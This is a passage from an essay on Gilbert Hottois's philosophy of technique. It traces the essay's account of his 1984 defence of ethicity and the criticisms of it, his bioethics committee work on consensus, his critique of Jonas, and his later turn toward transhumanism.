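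But Vacca also reports that for Hottois, preserving ethical sensibility requires preserving "natural-cultural" humanity, meaning human beings as evolution and culture have made them. Ageing is part of that humanity, so the treatment would be ruled out. Hottois had seen the difficulty in 1979, when he asked whether one can choose natural-cultural humanity without giving suffering an inalienable value. Anyone who banned the treatment to keep people natural would have to tell the old that their decline was worth preserving. Love would not decide the matter for the ban, because someone watching a parent lose her memory would want the treatment out of love.

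The criterion is therefore vague in the same way as Jonas's "authentically human life". One can reply that a vague rule may still be clear in the worst cases. A procedure that made people permanently docile would remove their ability to refuse, and we can see that this is a moral loss without a theory of human nature. The rule would exclude such procedures and leave the rest to prudence. That is less than Hottois hoped for, but the an-ethical imperative would not exclude any procedure.

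It is also unclear who could tell that ethicity had gone. As Hottois insists, people cannot know before the treatment what it will do to them. Afterwards, they might be unable to notice the loss. Untreated people living alongside them would be the best judges, because they could see whether the treated people still kept promises, felt remorse and came when somebody called for help. Prudence would then mean beginning with a few volunteers, preferring treatments that can be stopped, and not treating everybody at once. Goffi's treatment fails the second condition because it is permanent, but a version that people had to renew every year would meet it.

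These precautions also help with an objection to the whole argument. According to the third premise, human nature cannot be a fixed standard, yet the prudent person seems to need one to recognise damage to ethicity. Capurro's summary contains the start of an answer. He says that Hottois does not make man the measure of technique and only balances the situation by protecting the human race. Measuring technique would require ranking possible futures by how good they are for humanity, whereas protecting ethicity only requires recognising the loss of a single capacity, which people who still have it can do. Each generation can judge the next step and pass on the ability to judge the one after it.

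This answer fails if the steps are small enough. According to Vacca, Hottois himself remarked in 1979 that mutations need not be spectacular, since they can result from interventions that look benign and healthy, and can add up almost unnoticed. Each generation might then approve a slight change by its own standards, and the last might have no ethicity left. A written record of what earlier people cared about would help if later people could still understand it.

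### Capurro's criticisms

Capurro accepted much of the diagnosis but thought Hottois had not gone far enough. Hottois wanted to preserve human beings by preserving their values. Capurro thought this kept the old metaphysical idea of man as the being who has language and values, and merely cut it off from its divine origin. He asked why humanity should not be "overcome", as Nietzsche suggested. By this he meant extending moral thinking beyond dealings between human beings to every relationship between them and the world, not replacing people with something stronger.

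Overcoming in this sense would easily pass Hottois's test, since people must still be capable of moral thinking to extend it. Someone who means something more drastic is still asking a moral question, and so has a reason to preserve the ability to ask it at least until it is answered. Hottois also doesn't claim that values are eternal. He says that the choice for humanity has no foundation, which a metaphysician would be unlikely to say.

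Capurro is right about one step, though. Hottois moves from protecting ethicity to protecting natural-cultural humanity because, he says, nothing like ethics could exist without such humanity. He could know this only if he knew what altered beings would be like, and he denies that anybody can know that. Without this step, ethicity would still be worth protecting in any kind of being that had it. In a 2017 postface, Hottois listed among his disagreements with the book that he had abandoned its "essentialist and literary" style of philosophy.

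Capurro's other criticism concerns the opposition between language and technique. He thinks Hottois treats all human speech as an attempt to master things, and overlooks speech that lets things show themselves as they are, which Heidegger called phenomenology. Hottois's own description of technique is speech of this second kind, so he relies on something his theory leaves out. Capurro proposes to regard language itself as a model of technical evolution, an open event that nobody controls and that a community shapes by using it. This would allow a dialogue between language and technique.

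In section IV, Hottois does let speech and technique influence each other through human beings. Vacca gives the example of organ transplants, which changed what people understand by death. Hottois needs the two to be different, but not completely separate. He has a good reason to insist on the difference, because persuasion, unlike a sedative, leaves a patient free to disagree. If speech were just another technique, it would be hard to say why that matters, or to define ethicity at all.

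Besides prudence, Capurro recommends what Heidegger called *Gelassenheit*, or releasement, which means letting technique be what it is without fighting it or surrendering to it. This may well be a healthier attitude than Hottois's resistance. But hospital staff deciding whether to offer an irreversible treatment also need to know when to refuse, and prudence is more useful for that than releasement.

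## From the 1984 book to bioethics

In 1984 Hottois doubted that human moral categories could be used to judge techniques that might one day turn human beings into something else. Two years later he co-founded a bioethics centre, and he worked mostly in that field until the early 2000s.

Missa traces this "conversion" to an invitation from Wivina Demeester, the Belgian secretary of state for public health, who was planning a national colloquium for 1987 on bioethics in the 1990s. She wanted speakers from all the country's religious, philosophical and linguistic communities, but only the Catholic universities had studied the subject in depth. She needed a secular speaker and asked Hottois, who agreed because he regarded bioethics as part of the philosophy of technique. He and Charles Susanne founded their interdisciplinary centre in 1986, so if Demeester's invitation prompted his move into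 bioethics, she must have approached him well before the colloquium.

His scepticism mainly concerned the distant future, so it was less of an obstacle to work in bioethics than it might seem. Advising a government on embryo research does not require knowing what human beings will be like in a million years. Hottois learned about biomedicine from the scientists he met on committees, and later co-edited two encyclopaedias of bioethics, one of them with Missa.

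An international colloquium in Brussels in September 1987 led to *Évaluer la technique* ("Evaluating Technique"), a collection of ten papers that Hottois edited in 1988. Petit (1991), in *HOTTOIS, Gilbert, éd., Évaluer la technique*, found the papers very uneven and thought that most of them treated technique quite abstractly. But he credited them with showing that technique partly escapes human will, so that its ethical problems concern social choices and collective goals as well as individual acts. In 1988 Hottois, as quoted by Gnahy, called bioethics the most developed part of the philosophy of technique. Bioethics certainly had the concrete cases that Petit found lacking in the collection.

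### The middle way

Hottois proposed an ethics for technoscience in *Le paradigme bioéthique* (1990), subtitled "an ethics for technoscience". Legault (1993), in *Gilbert Hottois, Le paradigme bioéthique*, describes the book as an unusual text in which Hottois inserts seventy-five extracts from other works between stretches of his own argument.

The first five chapters restate much of the diagnosis. Hottois argues there that technoscience offers no guidance of its own, because it opens up possible futures without reference to a past or tradition that could make one more desirable than another.

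Hottois then set out three options. People can try everything technically possible, or they can renounce the whole enterprise and preserve human beings as nature made them. The middle way is to try some possibilities, according to criteria that people still have to work out. Hottois chose the middle way, as he had in effect done in 1984 when he recommended prudence. But he no longer put ethicity alone at the centre. He asked people to recognise how much symbols matter to human beings and not to turn any theory into dogma. His approach was pragmatic, in that people should admit they cannot foresee everything and still face each question with the knowledge they have.

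Legault objected that many people already take a middle way and disagree with each other. One doctor may offer in vitro fertilisation only to married couples and another to anybody who asks, yet both take the middle way of trying some possibilities and not others. Legault argued that Hottois has to say more about how reason can decide between them or else accept cultural relativism. The objection is fair, since people want an ethics to provide the criteria that they are still left to work out.

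### Accompaniment

Hottois called his alternative "accompaniment". According to Gnahy, the word entered medical vocabulary in the 1980s and 1990s as a term for the help carers give dying patients. The carer walks beside the patient, at the patient's pace, without choosing the path. Hottois thought philosophers should follow technoscience in a similar way. Gnahy contrasts this with the imperatives of Jonas and Fritz Jahr, a German theologian who used the word "bioethics" as early as 1927. Both men offered a rule that was supposed to hold at all times, whereas Hottois wanted procedures whose conclusions people could revise.

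Hottois gave two reasons in *Qu'est-ce que la bioéthique?* (2004), which Gnahy quotes at length. Research keeps producing things whose social effects nobody can predict, and modern societies contain many religions, moral traditions and interest groups. So many parties also have to negotiate a new standard that research has often overtaken it by the time it appears, and ordinary citizens need even longer to get used to an innovation.

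The comparison with nursing is imperfect. Unlike a dying patient, technoscience has no wishes for a carer to respect, and the people accompanying it sometimes have to stop it. Hottois allowed for this by saying that agreements can also forbid things. What he wanted to defend had also changed. In 1995 he said that the main thing at stake was protecting "effective freedom" and extending it to all individuals.

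### How two committees agree

Hottois sat on Belgium's national bioethics committee from 1996 to 2010 and also on the European Group on Ethics, which advises the European Commission. He compared the two bodies in an article with the same title as his 1990 book (Hottois 2005, in *Le paradigme bioéthique*).

The Belgian committee had about seventy members and substitutes, all volunteers, whom the authorities chose to balance Catholics against secular thinkers and left against right. It did not vote. Its opinions set out every position and the arguments for it, and the members had to agree only that the text recorded their views. Hottois calls this formal consensus. Of the 32 opinions from 1997 to 2004, only seven were unanimous or nearly so, and none of these dealt with embryos or the end of life.

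The first opinion, on euthanasia, contained four positions. Some members wanted to decriminalise it and others wanted no change. Two other groups would keep the prohibition but let doctors regularise an act of euthanasia under set conditions. One of these groups also required the doctor to discuss the decision with the care team, the family and an outsider named by the local ethics committee. Its position attracted the most members and, Hottois says, later inspired the Belgian law.

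The twelve experts of the European Group instead looked for one text they could all accept, which Hottois calls substantive consensus. Their opinion on stem cells allowed research on embryos left over from fertility treatment but ruled out creating embryos for research. Some members would have liked to forbid both, and others to allow both.

Hottois's ideal was somewhere between the two. He wanted people to agree on what to do while recording their different reasons. His model for this pragmatic agreement was the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, whose drafters accepted the same rules although they had very different ideas about human beings and the world. He thought a philosopher on a committee has no higher standpoint than anyone else, but can expose hidden assumptions and bad arguments, and play devil's advocate for a position the others have ignored.

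This partly answers Legault. Hottois insists that values, unlike tastes, have to be discussed, so a committee that only lists opinions has failed by his standards. But an agreement shows only what the members can accept, and if they all share a prejudice, no one may notice it. The Belgian committee also began with a commitment to human rights, which its procedure did not produce.

The committee's opinion on human cloning shows how much Hottois's thinking had changed since 1984. Members agreed that nobody should clone human beings in the current state of science, and that any clone born anyway would be a full human being. They disagreed about the future, with one group wanting a permanent ban because cloning would violate unchanging structures of human existence, including sexual reproduction and its cultural meanings. Hottois described this argument as conservative or even reactionary, and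 as theology in disguise. But it resembles his own 1984 argument that protecting ethicity requires protecting "natural-cultural" humanity. In a footnote he added that technoscience only seems to lie outside symbols, since it has its own imagery. He had given up the idea that the technical world is foreign to meaning, though he could still say that a drug works on people who understand nothing about it.

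### The patented mouse

The genetically altered cancer mouse shows how the two approaches differ. The 1984 rule protected the human capacity for moral experience, which a mouse with a tumour does not obviously threaten, so the rule offers little guidance on it. In the encyclopedia entry *Technoscience*, however, Hottois finds that the mouse raises therapeutic, economic, ethical and legal questions. The mouse also raises a political question, because the European Union and the United States were in conflict over whether to allow patents on living organisms.

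The entry does not settle these questions, but one can apply his method to them, which starts with experts using the methods of their own disciplines. Cancer researchers can say what they learn from the mouse that they can't learn from cells in a dish. Veterinarians can estimate how much the mouse suffers. Lawyers can say whether an animal legally counts as an invention, and economists can say whether a patent would fund more research or make it too expensive for small laboratories.

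The committee then has to hear people who agree on all these facts and still disagree. A religious member may think that nobody can invent a creature. An animal protection group may care about the pain but not the patent, while a patients' association wants a treatment soon. They might all accept a rule that allows the experiments only where no other model will do, limits the pain and gives public laboratories cheap access. Each would accept it for different reasons, and the committee would reopen the question once somebody developed a better model.

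The patent itself is a harder question, because the law either allows it or doesn't. Hottois would leave that decision to an elected parliament. He thought that if a committee recorded its members' dissent, the majority would at least remember that the minority had reasons.

Another difficulty is that the mouse cannot take part in the discussion. If every human party were indifferent to its pain, they could reach a valid pragmatic agreement that ignored it. In his Canal-U lecture, Hottois says that we should reduce the suffering of all living beings, not only of humans. That would protect the mouse, but he brings this value to the discussion, which might not produce it on its own.

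### Responsibility and conviction

Hottois's dislike of fixed rules also lies behind his 1996 criticism of Jonas. *Éthique de la responsabilité et éthique de la conviction* (Hottois, 1996) begins with eleven geneticists who in July 1974 called for a pause in certain experiments that recombined DNA. They feared infections and ecological damage, and did not ask whether recombining DNA was wrong in itself. In February 1975 a conference at Asilomar in California ended the pause and adopted containment rules that were stricter for more dangerous experiments. Scientists were to keep revising these rules as they learned more about the risks.

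This looks like Weber's ethics of responsibility, whose followers adjust their means, or even their goal, to the consequences they foresee. A doctor with an ethics of conviction tells a patient the truth however it affects her, while a doctor with an ethics of responsibility first considers how it will affect her. Weber meant these as pure types, which hardly anyone fits exactly.

Hottois argues that Jonas really belongs on the side of conviction, and cites Weber's observation that people of absolute conviction cannot bear a world in which good intentions cause harm. They may hope for a catastrophe that will prove them right, or be tempted to use force one last time to put the world in order. Hottois suggests rereading Jonas with this in mind, and says his work contains all of these elements, from the predicted apocalypse to the strong government whose violence does good.

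Taken literally, the charge fails, because Jonas tells people to consider the effects of their actions on future life, which a pure ethics of conviction ignores. He does share with it an end that no consequence could persuade him to give up. But Hottois himself says that Weber's responsible politician serves the greatness of the nation-state, and that an ethics of responsibility, followed through, depends on convictions. Having a conviction is therefore not enough to disqualify Jonas. Hottois had made a better complaint two years earlier, that Jonas thinks he has proved his end and so has no reason to negotiate about it. The suggestion about rereading adds little, since Hottois quotes nothing from Jonas to support it.

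Hottois closes the article by saying he believes that technoscience continues an old human effort to go beyond the condition each generation inherits, and that this now includes physically changing the body and the brain. In the same year he published *Entre symboles et technosciences* ("Between Symbols and Technosciences"), a collection of two decades of his articles. Damar Singh (1997), in *Gilbert Hottois, Entre symboles & technosciences*, quotes a passage from its last article in which Hottois hopes to combine the greatest operative power with the greatest love. In 1984 he had presented love as a counterbalance to technique, but now he wanted the two to grow together. Damar Singh objects that Hottois set out to remove humanity from the centre of creation and then put it back there as a kind of divine father. She was referring to the passage where he looks forward to gods who may one day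 come "from the Earth and not from Heaven".

### The late writings on transhumanism

In 2002, Hottois returned to the 1980s in two publications. One was *Species Technica*, a science fiction novel he had written in about two weeks in 1981. Its hero is a theorist of the technological mutation of man. In a dialogue printed with the novel, which Missa quotes, Hottois says that human beings and society will change, and that the real problem is to negotiate the changes so that they cause the least suffering and leave the most room for people to flourish. The other was a paper in Spanish for the proceedings of the first international congress on technoethics, the field Bunge had named (Hottois (2002)). The library of Hottois's university, however, files the paper under bioethics.

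He then turned to transhumanism, the movement to use technology to take human beings beyond their natural limits. Deprez (2018), in *Humain, transhumain*, reviews Hottois's main book on the subject, *Philosophie et idéologies trans/posthumanistes* (2017). Deprez says that Hottois never calls himself a transhumanist in the book but is clearly sympathetic. Hottois holds that human beings are natural cyborgs and that language is only one of their techniques. He thereby gives up the contrast between language and technique on which he had built *Le signe et la technique*, and with it his easiest way of explaining why persuading people differs from drugging them. He also defends a right to modify oneself and treats enhancement as both an individual right and a collective duty.

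Hottois added a postface, dated 2017, to a new edition of *Le signe et la technique*. About three pages cover the questions and criticisms that "have not changed", and then the style he had given up. The remaining eleven or so are about the posthuman and transhumanism. He calls the will of the transhumanists "supposedly good", which suggests that he still had some reservations.

In the 2017 book, as Missa quotes it, Hottois called the ethically conscious modification of human beings the best long-term bet for the species and its descendants. He gave a reason for this in his Canal-U lecture, where he said that a humanity that changes only its symbols will sooner or later die out physically, while one that can also change its body may have a chance. This argument is persuasive over millions of years, but it is little help to a committee that must soon decide about a particular implant, because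 a good bet on modification in general may include many bad modifications.

Deprez raises a more immediate problem. Transhumanists promise that anyone may refuse enhancement, but if people compete for jobs, those who refuse may fall behind, and they will be free to refuse only in theory. The usual reply is to offer enhancement to everybody, but this does not remove the pressure to accept it. Hottois is especially open to this objection because he had wanted to protect effective freedom.

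### One career or two?

Missa thinks Hottois worked throughout his life on one theme, the technical transformation of human beings. Missa's best evidence is the end of the 1976 thesis, where Hottois wrote that humanity's ultimate dignity might lie in "the audacity and the risk" of denying its own nature, though he added that he said so without exaltation. Missa sees in this passage the same choice that Hottois made in his last books. Missa returned to the work in *Gilbert Hottois y "Species Technica"* (2021), using unpublished documents.

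Others see a break. In the critical book *Gilbert Hottois et l'ontologie humaine* (2020), the Cameroonian philosopher Tsala Mbani places Hottois's transhumanism in a "second scientific life" and calls for political regulation to preserve the idea of man. It is the only book about Hottois in the French national library's online record (BnF's *Gilbert Hottois (1946-2019)*), and it has prompted a thesis at the University of Dschang in Cameroon, Haman Vondou's *Humanisme et transhumanisme* (2024). Gnahy, writing after the birth of the first gene-edited babies in 2018, is more sympathetic and values Hottois chiefly for his idea of accompaniment.

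Missa is right about the theme, but Hottois changed his mind about what to do. In 1984 he wanted to keep human beings roughly as evolution and culture had made them, but by 2017 he was betting on their modification. In the Canal-U lecture he says that Ellul stressed the autonomy of technique to the point of caricature, although he had once built on that idea himself. If Missa reads the thesis correctly, the cautious position of 1984 was the exception in Hottois's career rather than its starting point. Part of that position remains in the word "conscious" in the late formula, since beings who had lost all moral sense could not modify anyone in an ethically conscious way.
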